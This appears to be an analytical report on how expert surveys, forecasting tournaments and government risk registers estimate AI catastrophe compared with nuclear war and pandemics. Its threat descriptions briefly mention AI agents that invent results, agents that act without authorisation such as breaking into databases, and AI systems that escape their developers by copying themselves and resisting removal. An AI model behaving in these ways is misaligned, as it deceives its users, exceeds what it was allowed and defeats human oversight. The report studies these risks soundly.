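In this table, AI ranks last for a disaster with a million deaths but first for extinction, while natural pandemics fall from second to last. The same people gave both sets of answers on the same day, so the survey could support a headline calling AI the least of these dangers or the greatest, depending on the outcome chosen.

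The reason is that the estimated probability for AI falls relatively little as the threshold for deaths rises. Participants seem to have thought that if a superintelligent AI killed a million people, there was about an even chance that it would go on to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the equivalent estimate was less than one in a thousand.

The numbers deserve little weight. The report doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who travel to a conference on global catastrophe are unlikely to be typical even of specialists. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, though they suspected some meant zero. If so, the true medians were lower. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

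### The 2022 tournament

A much more careful comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or catastrophic risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate teams, which the organisers later merged so that each group had to consider the other's arguments. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

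Catastrophe had the same definition as in Wave 9, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. The AI and pathogen figures come from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists in that hazard | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists in that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
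| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. As in Oxford, AI ranked higher when the threshold was more severe. Participants argued that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and leave people alive in remote places such as Pacific islands. Some made a similar argument about AI, saying it would gain little from hunting down isolated communities, but others replied that a hostile AI system might have many methods and need to succeed only once.

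The specialists' columns are harder to interpret because different people answered for each hazard. The 12% comes from 30 AI specialists and the 8% from 13 nuclear specialists. These figures don't show that specialists as a group rank AI above nuclear war, since each group may see more danger in the subject it chose to study. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. The institute kept those questions out of the main event because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

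According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI.

### Why specialists and superforecasters disagreed

A general tendency among specialists to exaggerate danger doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two groups. When the organisers asked about extinction from natural causes such as asteroid strikes, both groups gave about 0.004%. They could calculate that risk from the historical record, but had to rely on judgement for the risks on which they disagreed.

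Different expectations about AI's abilities explain a surprisingly small part of the gap. The AI specialists expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high.

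The remaining disagreement was about what would happen next. People with higher forecasts doubted that researchers would learn in time to make AI systems act on human values, and expected companies and governments to hand over important work to those systems for efficiency. People with lower forecasts trusted regulation and ordinary caution to limit such use. The groups also disagreed about economic growth. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

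Participants who forecast high risk from AI also tended to forecast high risk from nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger thinks this may reflect a belief about whether the world is fragile or resilient. It could also reflect a belief that AI will make the other dangers worse. The tournament's results can't separate these explanations.

### Why debate did not close the gap

AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 after four months of paid debate. In their first private forecasts, the specialists put it at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute even that change to persuasion, since news during the tournament might have caused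 it.

Poor discussion is one possible explanation. Karger, who followed the exchanges, said some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing. Sometimes an expert cited a philosopher's published estimate and a superforecaster replied that it was only one man's opinion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained of slow replies, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous strangers. One commenter also pointed to the dropout rate, which was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

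Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour the explanation that participants looked for support for what they already believed, in a setting where they would not be embarrassed by being proved wrong. If participants had weighed the evidence impartially, learning each other's reasons should have brought their forecasts closer together. In line with this explanation, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

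The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether better discussion would narrow disagreement by bringing together 22 people with sharply different views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, according to Karger, but barely converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter, but expected even the most informative one they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

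Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. When the institute extended the horizon to 1,000 years and included a wider set of terrible outcomes, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. So a sceptic's very low estimate for this century doesn't necessarily mean they consider AI safe.

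### How far to trust the numbers

The most common objection is that the respondents chose themselves. About 500 people applied to join the tournament as experts, and the organisers picked from those. According to a commenter on the announcement, who quoted its report, about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has a long-standing interest in AI risk, so this could easily have raised the experts' median.

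Karger replies that selection can work in both directions. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend months forecasting one, and three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the risks were negligible. Karger also finds it reassuring that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies, but this is a weak defence if those studies drew on the same circles, as the Oxford survey did. A better remedy is to start from a defined population, as AI Impacts does when it surveys computer science authors. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly addresses the problem by recruiting prominent people from several professions. Their forecasts are similar across professions, which suggests that no single field is driving the panel's medians, though the panel includes only people who agreed to answer questions about AI every month.

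People may also be bad at expressing very small probabilities. Members of the general public lowered their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 2% to one in 30 million after the institute showed them the odds of some rare events. An institute employee, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute hadn't tested it on either group when Karger gave the interview in 2024.

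The problem is much worse for very small probabilities. The difference between 0.0018% and 0.01% is unreliable, and Wave 9's 0.08% for 2030 can be read only as "very unlikely". A forecast of 62% is much more reliable because people have daily experience of things that are somewhat more likely than not. Comparisons between hazards may also be more reliable than the numbers themselves. If people inflate all small probabilities, the order can still be right, although the ratios may be wrong.

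The most fundamental problem is the lack of feedback. Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether it rained. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback" and few good early indicators. Nobody will be able to score the forecasts for 2100 for decades, or ever if humans go extinct.

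The tournament's organisers tried to get around this by also asking participants to predict what superforecasters and other experts would say, and rewarding those who came closest. They had some evidence for this method from an experiment on short-term questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI specialists. The method also can't reveal a mistake that the whole group shares.

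Short-term results haven't shown which group forecasts better either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no link between accuracy on the questions settled so far and beliefs about long-run risk.

This objection applies to conventional hazards as well. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years by the time of the tournament, yet participants couldn't agree on how often to expect a nuclear catastrophe. Most started from zero, since no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", by which an event that hasn't happened in *n* years has, with 95% confidence, a yearly probability below about 3/*n*. Over 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which rules out very little.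 One team noted that the choice of starting point could change the answer tenfold or more. The long history of nuclear weapons makes forecasts of nuclear war somewhat better grounded than forecasts about AI, but they still aren't measurements.

### AI against war, pandemics and other hazards

In Wave 9, how experts rate AI's risk against that of conventional hazards depends on how capable AI becomes by 2030. If progress is rapid and AI can match the best humans by then, the median expert attributes about twice as much catastrophic risk to AI as to everything else combined. If AI is still only a capable assistant, the median expert attributes more than twice as much risk to everything else combined as to AI. Citing this panel as evidence that experts fear AI more than war and pandemics is therefore accurate only if the condition of rapid progress is included.

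Experts seem to see a similar amount of danger from conventional hazards whether progress is rapid or slow, but five times as much from AI if it is rapid. With rapid progress, they put the chance of catastrophe at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, they put the chance from AI at 2% and AI's share of the total risk at 30%. This implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. These remainders are rough because medians don't subtract exactly.

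Wave 9 didn't divide the remainder between nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, so AI might still be the largest single danger even with slow progress. The tournament did, and its superforecasters gave AI the second-highest probability of causing a catastrophe by 2100, behind nuclear weapons but ahead of natural and engineered pathogens. Those forecasts date from 2022 and didn't assume any particular pace of progress, so they can't show how the remainder in the newer survey should be divided.

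Tournament participants also did not treat the most likely catastrophe as the one most in need of money. According to Hadshar, the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share of both, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely. They gave more to nuclear weapons only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on any of the risks. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI risk was more underfunded.

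## Reading panels that rate AI harms on a severity scale

A forecast about one defined catastrophe leaves out smaller harms, which governments also have to plan for. Two studies asked AI specialists to rate both the likelihood and the severity of a range of risks, much as governments do. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. In an Australian study published in August 2025, 64 experts rated five national-scale threats using the UK government's risk assessment method. Both studies produced high figures for catastrophic harm, but those figures depend heavily on where the researchers set the boundaries between severity levels.

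### How the Delphi experts filled in the grid

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely the risk was to cause each level over the next five years. An expert who thought AI-enabled fraud would probably do severe damage could put 60 points on "severe" and spread the other 40 among the remaining levels. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the question.

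Experts did this twice, once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
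| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

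The other seven are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights violations and privacy violations. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, the average level weighted by the points. Like the World Economic Forum's average scores, it can hide very different views of the worst case, as with these two invented experts:

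| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 3.45 |
| Expert B | 0% | 0% | 55% | 45% | 0% | 3.45 |

If one expert sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and another sees none, their mean severity ratings can hide that difference. The mean also treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor. Readers interested in catastrophic risk should therefore look at the points assigned to level 5, the catastrophic level, before the mean.

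### Results with and without safeguards

Of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual, dangerous capabilities had the highest mean probability of catastrophic harm. These are AI abilities, such as deception, weapons design and hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. The table also includes misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against human goals or values.

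| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

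The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers and measuring how much the mean changed. The interval for dangerous capabilities shows roughly how far the result might have shifted with a different group of similar experts. All the experts could be wrong in the same direction, so we can't be 95% certain that the true chance of catastrophe lies between 16.9% and 26.4%. The intervals overlap so much that the order of these risks is uncertain.

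The ranking also depends on the measure. Experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but false information is in the top five by mean severity and misalignment isn't. A government worried mainly about the worst outcomes could easily pick the wrong priority from the published top five.

With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert argued that large models will keep consuming energy whatever the safeguards, and another that inequality is deeply rooted in existing economic systems. The figure for competitive races fell much further, from 16.6% to 7%.

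These drops are not reliable estimates of how well safeguards work. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the higher-rated risks may also have fallen most because safeguards against them are already under way, or because a high starting figure has more room to fall. They also kept the description of the safeguards short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. The difference between the scenarios therefore can't be attributed to any particular policy.

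Even with safeguards, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. These include exposure to toxic content and AI systems that perform worse for some groups than for others. It's hard to believe that each of these is that likely to do catastrophic harm in a world that is trying to prevent it. One expert called a catastrophe from toxic content alone unlikely but still assigned it a small probability. If many experts put a few percentage points in the most severe category as a precaution, the mean could reach 5% without any of them thinking catastrophe is a serious prospect.

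### Putting deaths, money and democracy on one scale

A scale that covers several kinds of harm implies an exchange rate between them, intentionally or not. On the Delphi scale, "substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about 100 casualties or $100 million. Both imply about $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" harm starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. At the lower levels' rate, a million deaths would correspond to $1 trillion.

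Financial loss is therefore the easier way for a harm to reach the top level. The original threshold of $10 billion would have made it easier still, but the researchers raised it after a trial with six experts because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale. A loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic", so an expert who expected one had to round it up or down.

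Experts also had to decide whether to add up losses over time. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the survey question covered harm over five years and didn't require it to come from a single event. One expert wrote that the cost of AI discrimination would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year with practical safeguards. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, so steady losses from biased hiring, lending and insurance could count as catastrophic without any single large event.

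Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors use statistical formulas to estimate kidney function, and some formulas overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The obvious alternative is an expensive blood test that some of the same patients might never receive. The severity level can depend on whether raters count all the deaths or only those the blood test would have prevented, and the scale doesn't specify which to count.

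Harms to democracy, rights and privacy are even harder to rate because they have no natural unit. Election interference is at the same level as a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million, which seems far too low for a campaign that changes a government. At the top, permanent authoritarian rule shares a level with 1 million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million.

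Such harms are still worth including. On a scale that counted only deaths, an AI-enabled dictatorship that ruled the world for centuries without mass killing would score as negligible. The study's own scale left out harm to AI systems themselves, which none of its ten kinds of harm covered, even though AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. Experts had to rate that harm under human rights, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about this. The researchers warn against taking the low scores to mean that the risk is unimportant.

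Because experts used the highest severity level that applied, adding another kind of harm to the scale can raise the probability of reaching the top level but cannot lower it. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance that a risk will kill a million people, a 5% chance that it will cost $100 billion and a 5% chance that it will cause global democratic collapse. If the three outcomes always happen together, the chance of catastrophic harm is 5%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The survey collected only the combined figure, so we can't tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities comes from the chance of mass death. Asking about deaths separately would have fixed this but made the survey longer.

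### Why the 24 figures can't be added

Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more add up to at least 210%. The total exceeds 100% because it counts the same catastrophe several times. For example, if a race between two companies leads one to release an unsafe system that criminals use to shut down hospitals, the harm could fall under competitive races, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

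If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89% or higher. If every smaller risk could become catastrophic only when the largest one did, the chance would be 21.5%. The survey can't narrow this range, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. So the finding that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't mean that experts expect a catastrophe by 2030.

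### Who answered, and how far they moved

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, whom they found through a database of researchers and professional contacts or through nominations by other participants. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 109 other panel members came through a public self-nomination form or the team's networks. Panel members needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from banks and other large firms.

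The researchers acknowledge that self-selection may have made the panel unusually worried, as critics said of the 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which may have raised the figures further and makes the risks harder to compare. Environmental harm and dangerous capabilities both scored 12% under safeguards, but no more than 34 people rated the first, while up to 120 people with very different backgrounds rated the second.

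One question avoided this problem by asking all the experts to choose up to three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Excessive reliance on AI came 8th, although the people who claimed expertise in it had ranked it 20th by severity. Weapons and power centralisation ranked high on both questions, so their positions look fairly reliable.

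Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The 21% dropout rate is less than half the rate among the tournament's experts, though the tournament required far more work from its participants.

In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's earlier answers and a summary of each set of comments. AI wrote the severity summary that was published as an example. The study's main text gives no figures for how far the ratings moved, which is a pity because an exchange of reasons is the main advantage of a Delphi study over an ordinary survey. Others could measure the movement from the public data, but stable ratings would be hard to interpret. The researchers filled in each expert's previous answers in advance, so an expert who changed nothing may have been unpersuaded or just short of time.

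A Delphi study doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. Saeri and colleagues set a formal test of consensus for questions such as who is responsible for each risk, but not for severity. They report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. On misalignment, one expert expected AI systems to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030, while another argued that AI has no goals of its own.

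### Beliefs, not measured frequencies

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes a long record of settled forecasts, and the researchers didn't select experts for their forecasting records. They wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and accepted that generalist forecasters might be better at judging probabilities. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

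That caution fits poorly with their argument that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable" and require action, for which they cite American guidelines on dam safety. A dam engineer can study how similar dams have failed and estimate how many people live downstream. The panel's 10% estimate has no comparable record behind it and combines deaths with financial losses and lost privacy. That estimate is a good reason to investigate a risk closely, but it can't show that the risk has crossed a safety limit designed for dams.

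### The Australian study

The *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* (Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn, 2025) came from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI legislation. Its 64 experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine deaths or A$20 million of damage) in Australia within five years. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it happened. "Significant" harm started at 41 deaths or A$200 million, "severe" at 201 deaths or A$2 billion, and "catastrophic" at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

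The five threats were:

- **Unreliable agents**, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user but do them badly or invent results.
- **Unauthorised agents**, which competently do something the user never asked for, such as breaking into a database.
- **Open-weight misuse**, in which people strip the safeguards from AI models that anyone can download.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities**, such as help with building biological weapons.
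- **Loss of control**, in which an AI system escapes its developer, for example by copying itself.

The results below come mainly from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government. Where it doesn't give a median, the table shows what the published shares imply.

| Threat | Median likelihood | Experts who said 55% or more | Median harm | Experts who said significant or worse | Experts who said catastrophic |
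|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 55% or more | 71% | Below significant | 48% | – |
| Open-weight misuse | 55% or more | 52% | Significant or severe | 67% | 17% |
| Unauthorised agents | 40–50% | 47% | Below significant | 43% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 33% | Severe | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | Catastrophic | 74% | 54% |

The experts rated unreliable agents as the most likely threat, but its median harm was one of the two lowest. Loss of control was the least likely and had the highest median harm. A single ranking would not have shown that likelihood and harm differed in this way. The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which was neither the most likely threat nor the most harmful.

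Experts disagreed widely about loss of control. Over half expected it to be catastrophic if it happened, but about a quarter expected less than significant harm. Small differences between threats mean little with 64 respondents, since the gap between 52% for open-weight misuse and 47% for unauthorised agents is only about three people.

The likelihood and harm columns also can't be combined into the probability of a given level of harm. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article about the study, lists access to dangerous capabilities as having a 40–50% likelihood and causing 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in annual damage if it happens. The likelihood was for harm that could be as small as about nine deaths or A$20 million, so the figures don't show that experts saw a 40–50% chance of hundreds of deaths. The Delphi format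 avoids this problem because experts gave each level of harm its own probability.

The same article compares the results with the UK government's assessments of conventional hazards. It finds loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and rates all five AI threats above attacks on public transport. The comparison with pandemics is weak because the top severity level has no upper limit, so 1,100 deaths and 100,000 deaths get the same rating. The comparison also sets a survey of 64 people beside assessments by another country's officials.

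The charity supports legislation, so how it chose those people matters. *Horizon 2* lists their fields as AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), adds that they came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories. Neither document explains how the charity found them or how many people declined, so their answers may not be typical of Australian specialists.

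The two studies aren't fully independent. Saeri led the Delphi study and contributed to the Australian report, whose lead author, Sadler, is a co-author of the Delphi study. If both studies suggest that AI is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

Between 78% and 93% of the Australian experts, depending on the threat, called the government measures in place in 2025 inadequate. In November 2026, the prime minister announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies, and the government plans a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

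### The same word with different thresholds

"Catastrophic" starts at 1,000 deaths in the Australian study and at 1 million in the Delphi study, a thousandfold difference. The financial thresholds are much closer. The Australian study's is A$20 billion (about US$13 billion), and the Delphi study's is US$100 billion, about eight times as high.

It's reasonable for the scales to differ somewhat, because the Australian one is for a country of about 28 million people and the Delphi study's is for the world. But size doesn't explain why the Delphi study's threshold is proportionally higher for deaths and lower for financial losses. Its threshold for deaths is about three times Australia's relative to population, while its financial threshold is under 0.1% of the world's annual output, compared with about 0.7% of Australia's.

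Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack killed 2,000 Australians and cost A$25 billion. Under the Australian experts' definitions, both the deaths and the cost would be catastrophic. On the Delphi scale, the deaths would be severe, while the cost, about US$17 billion, would fall between severe and catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two thresholds for deaths, 50 people and a tenth of humanity, which are below and above both studies' definitions, so readers can't compare any of these probabilities until the harms are on the same scale.

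## Finding AI in official risk matrices

The Australian researchers borrowed their method from the UK government, which keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register, for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The July 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. AI has no position of its own on the register's risk matrix, although the government is now paying to prepare for AI incidents. Its absence has more to do with how officials build the matrix than with how dangerous they think AI is.

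### How a risk reaches the UK grid

Each risk belongs to a government department or agency, whose officials start by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. For a pandemic, they assume an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. For river flooding, they assume a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and other essential services cut off for several weeks.

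The officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, models and expert analysis, and look five years ahead. For malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and look two years ahead. They then place the estimate in one of the grid's five likelihood bands. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), each band is about five times as likely as the one before. The top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely.

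For impact, officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They combine these into one overall score from 1 to 5, which depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The 2023 register and the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) give the same examples of what each level means:

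| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2. Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3. Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4. Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The level 3 figures, at least, seem unchanged in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes new entries at that level with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions.

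As in the Australian study, the top level has no upper limit. The financial loss treated as equivalent to one death rises from about £1 million at level 2, which starts at nine deaths or £10 million, to about £10 million at level 5, which starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion. Financial loss was the easier way to reach the top level on the Delphi study's scale, but it is much harder on the UK scale, where an AI failure that cost £5 billion and killed nobody would score only 4 for economic damage.

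Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then review the draft. They add information, point out uncertainties and look for inconsistent scores. The full assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data. Officials also rate their confidence in each assessment. On the page for an individual risk, they draw lines from its dot to show how far the true position might differ.

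Only six entries on the 2026 grid are rated catastrophic, the highest level of impact. They include a pandemic, a national power outage and the loss of drinking water. The pandemic is in the 5–25% likelihood band.

### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, and has been listed as a chronic risk ever since. The 2025 edition discusses it in a short passage after the grid. The passage gives two examples of harm, neither close to a catastrophe: AI could increase false information, and the country could become less competitive if it handles AI badly.

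AI also affects risks that are on the matrix. The government added seven risks in 2026, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Defence Online (2026) connects the update to AI, which is making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. The government gives all three attacks a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and rates their impact as moderate.

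At every update, officials must show how chronic risks such as AI interact with the events on the grid and make them worse. In principle, the score for a cyber attack therefore includes whatever AI adds, but the public can see only the total. Suppose that AI had doubled the chance of the attack on water infrastructure from 6% to 12%. The entry would have stayed in the same cell, so the grid would not have shown AI's effect.

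Two other new entries could easily involve AI, although readers who search the register only for an entry called "AI" will miss them. One covers interference in democracy, including a worsening of the online information space. The other is "digital resilience failure", a widespread IT outage like the one in July 2024. A faulty AI system could presumably cause such an outage, just as a faulty software update could.

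### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government covers long-running problems in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which describes 26 of them in seven themes, from terrorism and climate change to skills shortages. The analysis has no grid, and argues that probabilities and impact scores work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. It draws on a literature review, workshops about possible futures, and a map of which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each risk gets a few pages of description rather than a score, so readers can't tell whether officials consider AI a greater danger than, say, foodborne disease.

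The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It includes the possibility that AI will advance faster than safety measures, but most of the harms it describes are more familiar. AI systems may make biased decisions, and attackers may corrupt the data used to train them. Developers' use of personal data in training raises privacy concerns. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud, carry out cyber attacks and produce images of child sexual abuse. Automation may put people out of work and reduce tax revenue.

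In the short term, the compilers expect AI-generated disinformation to weaken trust in government and the media, and freely available models to help less skilled attackers. For the longer term, they are mainly uncertain about how many jobs AI will replace or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on limits. They don't discuss humans losing control of AI or a death toll in the millions in their account of the future.

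The compilers also suggest that organisations use the analysis by picking several chronic risks and writing a scenario in which those risks combine. In the worked example, attackers use AI to design ransomware, firms try to hire more security staff, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms exposed. The compilers warn groups against futures that are too utopian or dystopian, but also tell them not to limit themselves to what seems likely. This advice is sensible for a company running a short exercise, but it will tend to steer people away from the most extreme outcomes.

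### The government's AI risk register

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), replying as a Cabinet Office minister in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not answer yes or no. Jarvis pointed out that AI already appeared in the 2025 edition as a chronic risk, and added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI Risk Register. That register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

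The AI Risk Register dates from 2023. Clark (2024) told parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the department had set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, that autumn and made it responsible for the register. The register is meant to help the government track each risk and reduce its likelihood and impact.

The government doesn't appear to have published it. Neither minister directed members of parliament to a copy or gave a likelihood or impact for any of its entries. The February answer shows that officials have written loss-of-control scenarios and are tracking them. Outsiders can't tell what happens in those scenarios, how likely officials think they are, how they compare with a pandemic, or whether the department uses the same five levels as the National Risk Register.

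The classified assessment could also hold something the public can't see. The government has published far more of it since 2023. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts 89 risks in that edition and 38 in the 2020 edition. But officials still leave out a few highly sensitive risks, and they group some others together and plot only the average of their scores.

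### The rules that keep an AI catastrophe off the grid

Several rules would make it hard for a department to add an entry in which AI agents escape their developers, copy themselves to servers around the world, resist every attempt to remove them and eventually cause millions of deaths.

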